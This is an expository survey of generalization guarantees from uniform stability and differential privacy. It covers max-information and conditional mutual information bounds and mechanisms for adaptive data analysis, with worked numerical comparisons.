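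The learner gives a feature zero weight until its score comes close to this level. The weight then grows by γ/2 per unit of score, up to a limit proportional to γp. Swapping one training example changes each score by at most 2, and so each weight by at most γ. The loss at any test point depends on the largest weighted signs rather than their sum, so the loss stays within its range and the algorithm remains stable no matter how many features there are.

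On fresh data every feature is positive half the time, and the population loss is always 1/2. On the training data the exceptional feature is positive at least 5/8 of the time, which lowers the training loss by an amount of order γp. The weights never have to exceed that order, so the construction avoids the problem with the single sign.

Dewasurendra uses groups of features for p = 16, 64, 256 and so on, so that one learner works for all failure probabilities. Two further components, a small reward for memorised examples and an independent random sign, supply the γ and the sampling error. With probability at least e^(−p), the gap is then at least a constant times

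min{1, γp + √(p/n)},

for all p from 1 up to a constant fraction of n, provided that n is large enough.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen settled the remaining cases in November 2026 with a construction that needs only one threshold. They choose the number of features so that the chance of any feature being positive in more than about 3/4 of the training examples is at most 1/16. Near that threshold, requiring one more positive example makes the event at most 8 times less likely. The probability of exceeding the threshold by r examples therefore falls no faster than exponentially in r, while the resulting gap grows in proportion to γr. Their lower bound holds for every n ≥ 1 and p ≥ 1, with the constant 1/256. Together with the upper bound, it shows that the worst-case gap at failure probability e^(−p) is of order min{1, γp + √(p/n)}.

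Both learners are artificial, although Dewasurendra's uses an ordinary loss, the absolute error, with every label equal to 0. Particular methods may do much better, but proving it requires something besides γ and the range of the loss, such as convexity or a small variance.

### From a small gap to a small loss

An algorithm that ignores its data has γ = 0 but may still be useless, so a performance guarantee needs a bound on the training loss as well as on the gap. For the regularised minimiser, the training loss is easy to bound. If the loss is convex with Lipschitz constant 1 and the parameters have length at most 1, the penalty raises the training loss by at most λ/2 above that of the best model, and γ is at most 2/(λn).

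Feldman and Vondrák balanced these two effects with λ = log n/√n and showed that, with probability 1 − β, the population loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most order log(n/β)/√n. This confirmed a conjecture by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who had proved that the method is optimal on average. With the August 2026 bound, we can instead take λ = √(log(1/β)/n), and the excess loss falls to order √(log(1/β)/n), the same order as the sampling error for a model chosen before seeing any data.

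### One loss, and usually an average over coin flips

These bounds apply only to the loss for which we calculated γ. For example, if the model file contains a copy of the training data, a different loss can be 0 on the stored examples and 1 everywhere else, so the training loss is 0 and the population loss can be 1. Differential privacy, by contrast, gives a guarantee for every bounded loss.

For a randomised algorithm, researchers usually apply the theorems to the loss averaged over the algorithm's coin flips. For most datasets, this bounds the average gap, but an occasional run can still memorise its data. Bounding the gap for a single run requires stability for every fixed seed, often with a much larger γ.

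Under their mean-square condition, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the root mean square of the generalization gap over random seeds. The bound holds with high probability over the dataset and has the same rate as for deterministic algorithms. If the root mean square is 0.02, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most 1% of seeds give a gap above 0.2. Feldman and Vondrák note that their theorem bounds only the average gap over seeds, even for a differentially private algorithm, while theorems that start from privacy bound the gap of a single run with high probability.

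## What differential privacy guarantees about unseen data

As before, losses lie between 0 and 1 and the n examples are independent draws from P. A differentially private algorithm is uniformly stable under every such loss, so the bounds for stable algorithms apply to it. Proofs that use privacy directly give stronger results. They hold for a loss that someone picks after seeing the model, and they bound the gap of the model that a single run produced.

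### A loss chosen after seeing the model

Suppose an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm publishes a model. An auditor studies it and then chooses a function q that gives every example a value between 0 and 1. This could be the model's loss, its loss on one group of people, or something unrelated to what the training minimised. Write q(S) for the average of q over the training examples and q(P) for its expected value on a fresh example. Bassily and colleagues prove that

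|E q(S) − E q(P)| ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ,

where E averages over the dataset and all random choices.

The auditor's choice is post-processing, so the procedure from the data to q is private. We can now swap a training example zᵢ for a fresh one, as in the proof for uniform stability. By differential privacy, E q(zᵢ) is at most e^ε times the value it would have if the algorithm had trained on the fresh example instead, plus δ. zᵢ would then be a fresh example itself, so that value is E q(P). Averaging over i gives E q(S) ≤ e^ε · E q(P) + δ. The same argument in the other direction gives E q(P) ≤ e^ε · E q(S) + δ, and the bound follows because both averages are at most 1.

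The auditor can use any information, including full knowledge of P, except the dataset. The argument fails with uniform stability alone because the auditor can choose a function for which γ is 1, such as one that detects training examples stored in the model file.

The two one-sided inequalities can be more useful than the final bound. With ε = 1, e^ε − 1 is 1.72, so the final bound is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. But if the expected training loss is 0.01, the one-sided inequalities still imply that the expected population loss is at most 0.027 plus δ.

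For small ε, the final bound is larger than necessary. The tight constant for the stability of private algorithms improves it to about ε/2. The gap between training loss and population loss can reach about ε/4, even for a simple algorithm. Suppose x has very many equally likely values, and the model is a table that assigns a loss of 0 or 1 to each of them. The algorithm fills in the table by flipping a fair coin for each value outside the training set and a biased coin, which gives 0 with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), for each value in it. Replacing one example changes the coins at no more than two values of x, and the probability of any table changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the training loss is about 0.475 and the population loss is about 0.5.

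### A bound for a single run

A small average gap doesn't rule out large gaps in some runs. Bassily and colleagues therefore also prove a bound that holds with high probability. It requires

- ε < 1/3,
- δ < ε/4, and
- n ≥ (1/ε²) ln(4ε/δ).

If an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm outputs a function q with values between 0 and 1, then |q(S) − q(P)| is below 18ε with probability at least 1 − δ/ε. The probability is over both the sample and the algorithm's randomness, so the bound applies to the specific function a run outputs.

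The theorem also covers functions of the whole dataset that aren't averages, such as the error of the best decision tree of a given size. If swapping one example changes the function by at most Δ, the bound is 18εΔn. Here q(P) is the function's expected value on a fresh dataset.

If we write β for the failure probability δ/ε, the condition on n becomes ε ≥ √(ln(4/β)/n). The right-hand side is of the order of the sampling error for a function fixed in advance, so we couldn't expect a smaller bound. When an algorithm is more private than the condition allows, we can still apply the theorem with a larger ε. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the smallest ε allowed is 0.0245, and the bound is 0.44.

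A purely private algorithm satisfies the definition for every δ, so we can choose δ to suit the β we want. For fixed ε, the failure probability can be as small as 4e^(−ε²n), which falls exponentially with n.

### The monitor

Bassily and colleagues imagine a second algorithm, called the monitor, which runs the private algorithm on many samples and looks for the result with the largest gap, q(S) − q(P). The proof handles gaps in the other direction by including the negative of every function. Feldman and Vondrák adapted this argument for uniform stability in 2018.

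1. Draw T independent samples of size n, where T is about ε/δ, and run the private algorithm on each.

2. Suppose that a single run had a gap of 18ε or more with probability at least δ/ε. Then at least one of the T gaps would be that large at least half the time, so the expected largest gap would be at least 9ε.

3. The monitor, which knows P, picks one of the T runs at random, with probability proportional to e^(εn·gap). On average, the gap it picks is within ln(2T)/(εn) of the largest. The condition on n makes this difference less than ε.

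4. Replacing one of the nT examples affects only one run, so the T runs together are still (ε, δ)-differentially private. To calculate the gaps, the monitor has to look at the samples again, and making the choice privately costs another ε. The monitor's output, which consists of a function and the number of its sample, is therefore (2ε, δ)-differentially private.

5. By the exchange argument, the chosen function has an expected gap below 8ε on its own sample. With the ε from step 3, the expected largest gap is below 9ε, which contradicts step 2.

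In step 5, each of the T samples the monitor might choose adds δ, for a total of Tδ, or about ε. If T were much larger than ε/δ, this term would dominate, which is why the failure probability is δ/ε.

The monitor's task is easier if the algorithm publishes an estimate a of q(S) along with q. The monitor can then pick the run with the largest error |a − q(P)|, which it can calculate from the published outputs and P without looking at the samples again. This choice is now post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Bassily and colleagues prove that if ε = α/64, δ = αβ/32, and a is within α/8 of q(S) except with probability αβ/16, then a is within α of q(P) except with probability β. This is a strict privacy requirement, since an error of at most 0.1 requires ε ≈ 0.0016.

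### How often large gaps can occur

The failure probability δ/ε is the best possible up to a constant factor. To show this, Bassily and colleagues take a continuous distribution P and split the dataset into 1/α blocks of αn examples, for some α > δ. Their algorithm publishes each block in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing from it. Swapping an example affects only one block, so the algorithm is (0, δ)-differentially private.

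Let q be 1 on the published examples and 0 everywhere else. Then q(P) = 0, but q(S) is at least α if the algorithm publishes any block. The algorithm publishes a block with probability at least δ/(2α). For α = 18ε, this lower bound is δ/(36ε), while the theorem's upper bound is δ/ε.

The same algorithm has total variation stability δ because ε = 0. With δ = 0.001, for example, a gap of 0.1 or more occurs in at least 0.5% of runs. So under total variation stability, the probability of a gap of size α may fall only in proportion to 1/α.

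Bassily and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form. Suppose an algorithm has total variation stability α/4 and outputs an estimate of q(S) with an average error of at most α/2. Then the estimate differs from q(P) by at most α on average, and by Markov's inequality, the probability that it differs by more than t is at most α/t.

### Drawing the data again

Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, replace the monitor with a simpler thought experiment. After the algorithm publishes its output, we discard the dataset and draw a new one from the posterior distribution, the distribution of datasets given that output. The new dataset and the output have the same joint distribution as the original dataset and the output, so if a large gap is unlikely on the new dataset, it is equally unlikely on the original.

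For pure differential privacy this leads to a short proof. Fix any output.

1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that zᵢ = x is P(x) multiplied by the probability of the output given zᵢ = x and divided by its overall probability. Differential privacy keeps this ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε, even if we already know z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁.

2. The expected value of q(zᵢ), given the output and the earlier examples, therefore lies between e^(−ε)q(P) and e^ε q(P). It differs from q(P) by at most e^ε − 1.

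3. Now reveal the examples one at a time. Each q(zᵢ) differs from its expected value by an amount that averages 0 given everything revealed so far. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences, bounds the average of these differences by √(2 ln(2/β)/n) except with probability β.

Hence, with probability at least 1 − β,

|q(S) − q(P)| ≤ e^ε − 1 + √(2 ln(2/β)/n).

With n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, this is 0.043, about a tenth of the 0.44 from the monitor argument.

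If δ > 0, a few outputs can reveal a great deal about the data, such as someone's complete record. Jung and colleagues show that such outputs are rare. For any d > 0, the posterior mean of q is within e^ε − 1 + 2d of q(P) with probability at least 1 − δ/d.

They combine this with a condition on the published estimate. Suppose the estimate is within α of q(S) except with probability β. It must be just as accurate on the new dataset, although the algorithm published it before we drew that dataset. It must therefore be close to the posterior mean, and in fact within α + c of it except with probability β/c, for any c > 0. Adding the two errors shows that the estimate is within

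α + e^ε − 1 + c + 2d

of q(P) except with probability β/c + δ/d. To see the improvement, take an estimate that is within 0.0125 of q(S), as the monitor theorem required for a total error of 0.1. If β = δ = 10⁻⁶ and c = d = 0.0002, we can guarantee the same total error with 99% probability for ε up to about 0.083. This is more than 50 times the ε of 0.0016 that the monitor theorem needed.

### Counting information

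Another approach is to measure how much the output reveals about the whole dataset. The mutual information I between the output and the dataset is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability on the actual dataset and its probability averaged over datasets. As Steinke and Zakynthinou explain, an ε-differentially private algorithm has I ≤ ε²n/2. Each example contributes at most ε²/2, the same bound as for the average privacy loss. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the output contains at most 50 nats of information about the data, or about 72 bits.

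To get from information to the gap, we can use a standard inequality. For any quantity X that depends on the dataset and the output,

E[X] ≤ I + ln E₀[e^X],

where E₀ is the expectation when we pair the output with an independent dataset. Let X be λ times the gap. On an independent dataset the gap is just sampling error, so E₀[e^X] ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)). The average gap is therefore at most I/λ + λ/(8n), and the best choice of λ gives √(I/(2n)). With I = ε²n/2 this equals ε/2, which agrees with the exchange argument. Steinke and Zakynthinou quote the simpler bound √(2I/n), which gives ε.

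Mutual information can be infinite for algorithms that barely overfit. If P is continuous, a single example contains infinitely many digits, so I is infinite for an algorithm that publishes one training example.

Steinke and Zakynthinou solve this with conditional mutual information (CMI). Their setup draws n pairs of examples from P, and a fair coin flip for each pair decides which example goes into the training set. CMI measures how much the output reveals about the n coin flips to someone who already knows all 2n examples. Each example now contributes at most one bit, so publishing k training examples reveals k bits, and CMI never exceeds n bits.

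The average gap is at most √(2·CMI/n), with CMI in nats, and the mean squared gap is at most (3·CMI + 2)/n. These results also apply to weaker conditions than differential privacy:

- Total variation stability τ implies CMI ≤ τn. The mean squared gap is then at most 3τ + 2/n.
- KL stability limits the average privacy loss to some κ for every pair of neighbouring datasets, and implies CMI ≤ κn. The mean squared gap is then at most 3κ + 2/n.

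Pure differential privacy with ε = 0.01 implies κ ≤ 0.00005. At n = 10,000, the root-mean-square gap is then at most 0.019, so by Chebyshev's inequality the gap exceeds 0.19 in at most 1% of runs.

A bound on CMI can't guarantee exponentially small failure probabilities, because CMI is an average. Steinke and Zakynthinou consider an algorithm that overfits completely with probability p and otherwise ignores its data. This algorithm's CMI is only about pn, so a bound on CMI can't guarantee a failure probability below CMI/n.

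### Why uniform stability doesn't fit

CMI measures everything the output reveals about which examples were chosen for training, whereas uniform stability limits only how much replacing one example can change the loss. Suppose an algorithm returns the exact mean of n numbers drawn from a continuous distribution between 0 and 1. Under the loss |w − z|, it has γ ≤ 1/n. But the 2ⁿ training sets that can be chosen from the n pairs almost surely have different means, so anyone who knows the pairs can work out every coin flip from the output. The CMI is therefore n bits, the maximum.

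Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore define evaluated CMI, which counts only the information in the model's losses on the 2n examples, so a copy of the training data in the model file no longer adds to it. The resulting guarantee covers only the chosen loss, as with uniform stability.

Even so, a small γ doesn't ensure a small evaluated CMI. In the example, the distances |w − z| from the mean to two known numbers determine the mean exactly, so the evaluated CMI is still n bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore replace the algorithm and the loss with noisy versions. The evaluated CMI is then at most γ²n²/(2σ²), where σ is the scale of the noise. If γ = 1/√n, this bound is below n bits only when σ exceeds about 0.85, nearly the whole range of the loss.

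### Max-information

To bound rare failures, we need a worst-case measure of information. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced one in 2015, called approximate max-information. It is the smallest k such that, for every set O of pairs of outputs and datasets,

Pr[(A(S), S) ∈ O] ≤ e^k · Pr[(A(S), S*) ∈ O] + β,

where S* is a fresh dataset, independent of S. This has the same form as differential privacy, but it compares the model's own training set with an entirely new one.

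Let O contain the pairs for which the gap is larger than t in either direction. For an independent dataset, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of such a pair by 2e^(−2nt²). For the actual training set, the probability is therefore at most 2e^(k − 2nt²) + β.

For pure differential privacy, the 2015 bound is k ≤ nε²/2 + ε√((n/2) ln(2/β)). Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, improve it to

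k ≤ nε²/8 + ε√((n/2) ln(1/β)).

If we add ln(1/β) to the right-hand side, we get exactly the square of ε√(n/8) + √(ln(1/β)). Choosing t to match gives a simple result. Except with probability 3β,

|q(S) − q(P)| ≤ ε/4 + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

The last term is the usual sampling error for a function fixed in advance, so choosing q from the data adds only ε/4 to the bound. For small ε, the algorithm with biased coins shows that we can't replace 1/4 with a smaller constant.

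The next table compares the bounds for pure differential privacy when the total failure probability is 1%.

| Bound | n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 | n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 | n = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, Bassily and colleagues | 0.44 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Posterior, Jung and colleagues | 0.043 | 0.138 | 0.108 |
| Max-information, 2015 | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| Max-information, 2026 | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
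| Function fixed in advance | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |

The 2026 improvement matters most when nε² is large. When ε is small compared with 1/√n, sampling error dominates and the two max-information bounds are nearly equal.

Lampert and colleagues also give explicit bounds for δ > 0, but no finite bound on k is possible unless β ≥ nδ. For example, the lottery that publishes each record with probability δ publishes at least one with probability close to nδ, and if P is continuous, an independent dataset almost surely doesn't contain that record. With n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, we can't choose β below about 1%. The monitor theorem doesn't have this factor of n because it concerns averages, and publishing a single record hardly affects an average over 10,000 examples.

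Lampert and colleagues avoid this restriction for Gaussian noise by analysing the noise directly. The regularised minimiser with n = 10,000 needed noise with a standard deviation of about 5.26 times its sensitivity to reach ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. With β = 0.01, their direct bound gives k ≈ 790, while the general bound for this ε and δ gives only k ≤ 10,000. For any loss between 0 and 1, the gap is then at most about 0.2 with probability 98%.

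### The two guarantees side by side

| | Uniform stability γ | Pure differential privacy ε |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | At most γ | At most about ε/2 |
| High-probability bound | Order γ log(1/β) + √(log(1/β)/n) | ε/4 + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) |
| Loss | The one used to calculate γ | Any loss between 0 and 1, even one chosen after seeing the output |
| Randomised algorithms | Usually the average over coin flips | The output of a single run |

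Under uniform stability, the stability term grows with log(1/β), which is about 21 for β = 10⁻⁹, while the term ε/4 under pure differential privacy doesn't depend on β. A stable learner can respond strongly to a rare dataset, because many small changes of size γ can add up in the same direction. Under differential privacy, each example's posterior distribution stays within a factor of e^ε of P for every output, including the rarest, so only sampling error can produce a gap much larger than ε.

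We lose this advantage if we convert ε to γ and then use a theorem about uniform stability. An algorithm with ε = 0.01 has γ ≤ 0.005. For n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the August 2026 bound for stable algorithms then gives about 3.1, which is useless, while the direct bound is about 0.02.

The bound for a single run also rules out algorithms that occasionally memorise their data, whereas averaged uniform stability allows them. An algorithm that sometimes returns a lookup table of its data can't be purely differentially private, because it could never return a table containing a particular person's record if that person weren't in the data.

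The auditor may choose the loss after seeing the model, but must not see the training data, since the auditor could then choose a function that equals 1 on exactly the training examples. The high-probability bound applies to the function the auditor selects, not to all possible functions at once.

For a single known loss function, uniform stability usually gives a comparable guarantee while sacrificing much less accuracy. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and λ = 0.1, the regularised minimiser has an average gap of at most 0.002 without any noise. Reducing the ε/4 term to 0.002 would require ε = 0.008. Output perturbation with pure differential privacy would then add a noise vector with an average length of 0.25 times the number of parameters. For a model with ten parameters, that length is 2.5, enough to change the loss by more than its entire range.

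## Reusing the same data after seeing an output

Uniform stability loses its advantage when an analyst keeps asking new questions of the same sample.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A statistical query asks for the average q(P), over a population P, of a function q with values between 0 and 1, such as the share of patients who have a disease. In adaptive data analysis, an analyst asks k statistical queries in turn and may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. A mechanism answers the queries using a sample S of n independent draws from P, and the analyst sees only the answers. With probability at least 1 − β, all k answers must be within α of the population averages. This must hold for every analyst, including one trying to make the mechanism fail.

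The analyst can be one person, a series of research groups publishing papers on the same data, or a training algorithm that queries the data for the average gradient at a point and uses the answer to pick the next point.

If the analyst fixes all k queries in advance, the mechanism can return the sample averages q(S). By Hoeffding's inequality, n = ln(2k/β)/(2α²) examples are enough. For 10,000 queries with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that is only 645 examples.

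### Two ways to overfit with exact averages

Swapping one example moves a sample average by at most 1/n, so each answer is very stable. Yet Smith notes that two adaptive queries can be enough to overfit completely, because the low-order digits of the first answer can reveal the whole dataset.

For instance, suppose the examples are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, all equally likely, and n = 1,000. The analyst first asks for the average of q₁(x) = 1001^(−x) and multiplies the answer by 1,000. In base 1001, the x-th digit after the point is then the number of times x occurs in the sample. No count exceeds 1,000, so each fits in one digit. The second query, q₂, is 1 on the numbers in the sample and 0 on all others. Its sample average is 1, but its population average is at most 0.001.

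This attack needs an answer with millions of digits, so rounding would stop it. Smith's other example works with ordinary yes-or-no queries. Each person in the dataset has k − 1 yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label, all independent fair coin flips, so no rule can predict the label better than chance.

1. The analyst asks k − 1 queries, each for the share of people whose label matches a particular feature.

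2. The analyst keeps the features that match more than 50% of the time.

3. The last query asks how often a majority vote among these features predicts the label correctly.

The true accuracy is 50%, but Smith reports a sample average of 55% when k = n/10 and 67% when k = n. (A normal approximation gives slightly higher figures, 57% and 71%.) With n = 10,000, a feature that passes the test matches the label in about 50.4% of the sample, on average. The sample average is much higher because the vote combines thousands of features that all err slightly in the same direction.

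The gap grows in proportion to √(k/n), so answering with exact averages takes about k/α² examples when the queries are adaptive, compared with log(k)/α² when the analyst fixes them in advance.

### The analyst as part of the algorithm

In the voting example, the analyst is part of the algorithm and reacts sharply to small changes. Swapping one training example changes each feature's score by at most 1/n, but it can push some scores past 50%, which changes the set of features that vote.

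One remedy is to split the data into k parts and answer each query from a fresh part. This makes adaptivity harmless, but the 10,000 queries then require 645 examples each, or 6.45 million in total.

Differential privacy allows the mechanism to reuse the whole sample. Bassily and colleagues treat the mechanism and the analyst as a single algorithm that outputs the full record of queries and answers. If the mechanism adds enough noise to each answer, this record is differentially private however the analyst behaves. The analyst's choices cause no further privacy loss because they are post-processing of earlier answers, and adaptive composition bounds the total loss from using the data repeatedly.

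### The transfer theorem

By the transfer theorem, answers are accurate if they are both private and close to the sample averages. Privacy alone isn't enough, because a mechanism that answers 1/2 to every query is perfectly private but can be inaccurate.

The earlier bound by Jung and colleagues for a single published estimate also covers k answers. If all k are within α′ of their sample averages except with probability β′, then for any c, d > 0 they are all within α′ + e^ε − 1 + c + 2d of their population averages except with probability β′/c + δ/d. The number of queries doesn't appear in this bound because someone who knows P could read the record and pick the query with the largest error. That choice is post-processing, so the bound for one query covers the worst of all k. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues had bounded the error of each query separately, which required δ of order (β/k)^(1/α).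 With k = 10,000, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this is about 10⁻⁵³. Bassily and colleagues need only a δ of order αβ, or 0.005.

To see how many examples this saves, suppose the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each sample average. We ignore constants and logarithms.

1. The answers stay within α of the sample averages if σ is about α.

2. One answer has a privacy parameter of about 1/(nσ), so by advanced composition k answers have about √k/(nσ).

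3. The transfer theorem requires this total to be about α as well. Setting √k/(nα) = α gives n ≈ √k/α².

For k queries, we therefore need about √k/α² examples instead of k/α².

### Ten thousand queries

Take k = 10,000, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 again, with n = 1,000,000, σ = 0.008 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With Jung and colleagues' formulas for Gaussian noise, the total error has three parts:

- All 10,000 noise terms are below 0.049 in size, except with probability 10⁻⁵.
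- The record has ε ≈ 0.048, so e^ε − 1 ≈ 0.049.
- With c = d = 0.0004, the remaining terms add 0.0012, and the total failure probability is 0.05.

The sum is about 0.099, just within the target. A million examples are enough, compared with 6.45 million for data splitting.

With the constants in Bassily and colleagues' theorem, the same calculation gives about 55 million examples, far more than splitting the data requires. Jung and colleagues cite such large constants as a major reason the method had had little effect on practice. With their own smaller constants, adding noise takes fewer examples than splitting once there are more than a few hundred queries at this accuracy. It still takes far more than the 645 examples needed for queries fixed in advance.

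Smith describes a reusable holdout, where the analyst explores most of the data freely, without added noise, and uses the private mechanism only to check conclusions on the rest.

### The smallest possible sample

Smith cites lower bounds by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman that limit how much a better mechanism could reduce the number of examples needed. For any mechanism, there are a distribution and an analyst for which the error is at least of order √k/n, so n must be at least of order √k/α. Even a single query needs about 1/α² examples.

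If the answers must also be close to the sample averages, the lower bound rises to √k/α². The transfer theorem assumes such answers, so Gaussian noise is close to optimal among mechanisms that rely on the theorem. A mechanism can do better only if its answers are not always close to the sample averages.

*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) presents such a mechanism and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The last column of the table shows the sample sizes for k = 10,000 and α = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

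| Method | Order of n | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance | 1/α² | 10,000 |
| Exact averages or data splitting | k/α² | 100,000,000 |
| Gaussian noise | √k/α² | 1,000,000 |
| Gribelyuk and colleagues | √k/α + 1/α² | 20,000 |

Their mechanism divides the sample into about log(1/α) blocks and gives each example a weight. Each block's predicted answer to a query is a weighted average over its examples. All weights within a block start equal.

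1. For each query, the mechanism privately compares the predictions of neighbouring blocks.

2. If two predictions differ by more than a threshold τ, which is α divided by a logarithmic factor, it adjusts the weights to bring them closer together and starts comparing again from the first block. The last block always keeps equal weights.

3. Once all neighbouring blocks agree, it publishes the first block's prediction with some noise.

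The first block needs only a roughly constant ε, so its plain averages may be wrong by much more than α. But there are weights that cancel the bias for all k queries at once. Given the published record, each example follows a distribution that differs from P by a factor usually between e^(−ε) and e^ε, and the example's weight is the inverse of this factor.

The mechanism starts without these weights and finds good enough ones through its corrections. In a simplified version with one learning block, each correction reduces a measure of the remaining distance by at least a constant times τ². This measure starts at no more than ε², so there can be only about ε²/τ² corrections. In the full version, later blocks take part in fewer corrections and can therefore be more private with the same number of examples.

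Only the first block publishes k answers. Its total privacy parameter, √k/(nα), can be roughly 1 instead of α, which gives n ≈ √k/α. The other blocks account for the 1/α² term.

When the possible examples come from a known finite set X, the mechanism can answer far more queries by keeping an estimate of the whole distribution P. It answers from this estimate and updates it only when a private check finds an error. Gribelyuk and colleagues show that about √(log |X|)/α² examples are enough, up to factors logarithmic in k. The lower bound for large k is √(log |X|)/α + 1/α², so a gap remains.

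Maintaining the guess takes time proportional to |X|, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for examples with 100 yes-or-no features. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient mechanism can answer many more than n² queries in general.

### Is randomness necessary?

Differential privacy requires randomness, which can also help a mechanism stay accurate over more queries. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any deterministic mechanism into an error above 0.1 with about n log n queries. Randomised mechanisms can answer about n² queries accurately.

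The attack is easiest to understand for a mechanism that uses only a query's values on its sample. Suppose the examples are whole numbers from 1 to N. The analyst simulates the mechanism on every possible dataset and keeps a list of those consistent with the answers so far.

Consider the queries "is x at most j?" for j from 0 to N. As j increases, an accurate answer must rise from near 0 to near 1. Moving from j − 1 to j can change the answer only on datasets that contain j, and for most j these are a small fraction of the list of remaining datasets. So at some j, about half of the remaining datasets lead to an answer above 1/2, and the rest to a lower one. The answer the analyst receives to that query eliminates about half the list. With n = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000, about 20,000 such queries identify the sample, and the analyst can then ask a query that overfits it.

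A deterministic mechanism can still answer about n² queries if the analyst has limited computing power. It extracts a few random bits from the sample and stretches them with a pseudorandom generator, whose output the analyst can't distinguish from true randomness.

### Accuracy without privacy

A mechanism can be random and accurate without being private. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, studies queries that are each computed on a small random part of the sample and return one of a few possible values. To answer a statistical query q, the mechanism draws m examples at random from the sample. For each drawn example x, it records 1 with probability q(x) and 0 otherwise, and it returns the fraction of 1s.

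Blanc proves that k such answers contain at most 4km/n units of mutual information about the sample. The earlier bound √(I/(2n)) then limits the average gap of any query chosen from them to √(2km)/n. About 1/α² votes are enough to put an answer within α of the sample average, so n ≈ √(2k)/α² also keeps the average gap below α. Apart from constants and logarithms, this matches the sample size required with Gaussian noise. The error is smaller for rare properties. Under the same settings, it is at most 0.05 when the true share is 50% and at most 0.01 when the share is 1%.

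This mechanism may not protect individuals at all. With k = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the formula gives about 14,000 examples and 100 votes per query. Suppose an analyst asks the same query all 10,000 times, and its value is 1 only for one person's record. The mechanism casts a million votes in total. If the record is in the sample, about 70 of those votes will be 1; otherwise, none will. The answers are accurate for the population, but they reveal whether the sample includes that person.

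So what does a mechanism need, if not privacy? Ligett and Shenfeld (2020), in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, propose local statistical stability. Choose a member of the sample at random. Before we see any output, this member has distribution P. The stability loss of an output is the total variation distance between P and the member's distribution given that output. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-locally statistically stable if, for every set R of outputs,

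Pr[R] · (average stability loss over R − ε) ≤ δ.

Outputs with a loss above 2ε then have a total probability below δ/ε.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their expected values for any query with values between 0 and 1. If an output has a large stability loss, the analyst can next ask a query whose expected sample average, given that output, is far from its population average. If the loss is small, no such query exists. The condition is therefore sufficient for accuracy on the population when the mechanism's answers are close to the sample averages. It is also necessary if the analyst can ask one extra query.

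In the attack with low-order digits, the first answer has a stability loss of at least 0.999. Publishing one random training example from a continuous distribution has a stability loss of only 1/n, even though it protects nobody's privacy.

Differential privacy implies local statistical stability and is easier to check. Local statistical stability depends on the distribution P, and composition requires each step to be stable under every distribution that the earlier answers could lead to. Differential privacy must hold for every dataset, so we can verify it without knowing P.

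### Short records and dense distributions

Another way to avoid overfitting is to ensure that only a few query sequences are possible. We can then apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once. Smith describes a mechanism of this kind that needs about r·log(k)/α² examples if the analyst asks the queries in r rounds and chooses each round's queries using only the results of earlier rounds. The majority-vote example has two rounds, however many features there are.

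*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) uses a similar argument without limiting the number of rounds. The mechanism must be able to sample from a known reference distribution, and P must give each example at most 1/λ times its reference probability. If the feature distribution is known and only the labelling rule is unknown, this holds with λ = 1/2.

The mechanism answers from an approximation of the sample, which it updates only when an answer is too far from the sample average. It makes at most about 1/(λα²) updates, so once we fix the random choices, a short list of updates determines the whole interaction. About log(k/α)/(λα⁴) examples are enough for k queries, and the mechanism runs efficiently even when k is far above n². The limit of about n² queries applies to mechanisms that have to work for every distribution, so it doesn't contradict this result.

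Because of the factor 1/α⁴, the method needs fewer examples than Gaussian noise only when k is very large. If we ignore constants and set α = 0.1 and λ = 1/2, k must exceed about 14 million queries.

### When the examples are not independent

All these sample sizes assume independent examples. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) allows correlated examples but restricts the analyst to concentrated queries, whose averages on a fresh dataset would very probably be close to their true means. The exact sample averages would be accurate for such queries if the analyst fixed them in advance. With adaptive queries, any mechanism that adds independent noise from a fixed distribution to the sample averages can fail after about n queries, compared with n² for independent data.

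The construction divides the possible examples into groups. The sample contains one randomly chosen element from each group, repeated many times. With n = 10,000, there could be 100 groups and 100 copies of each chosen element. Each query is nonzero only within one group, so its average always lies between 0 and 0.01 and is automatically concentrated. But the answers gradually reveal which element was chosen from each group. The dataset has 10,000 entries but only 100 independent draws, the square root of n.

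Rapoport and colleagues also show that adding noise is enough for about n queries, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses techniques from differential privacy, but it compares the real mechanism with an imaginary one that adds the same noise to the population averages. As long as the sample averages stay close to the population averages, the two mechanisms give answers with similar probabilities, so an analyst can learn little about how the sample differs from the population.

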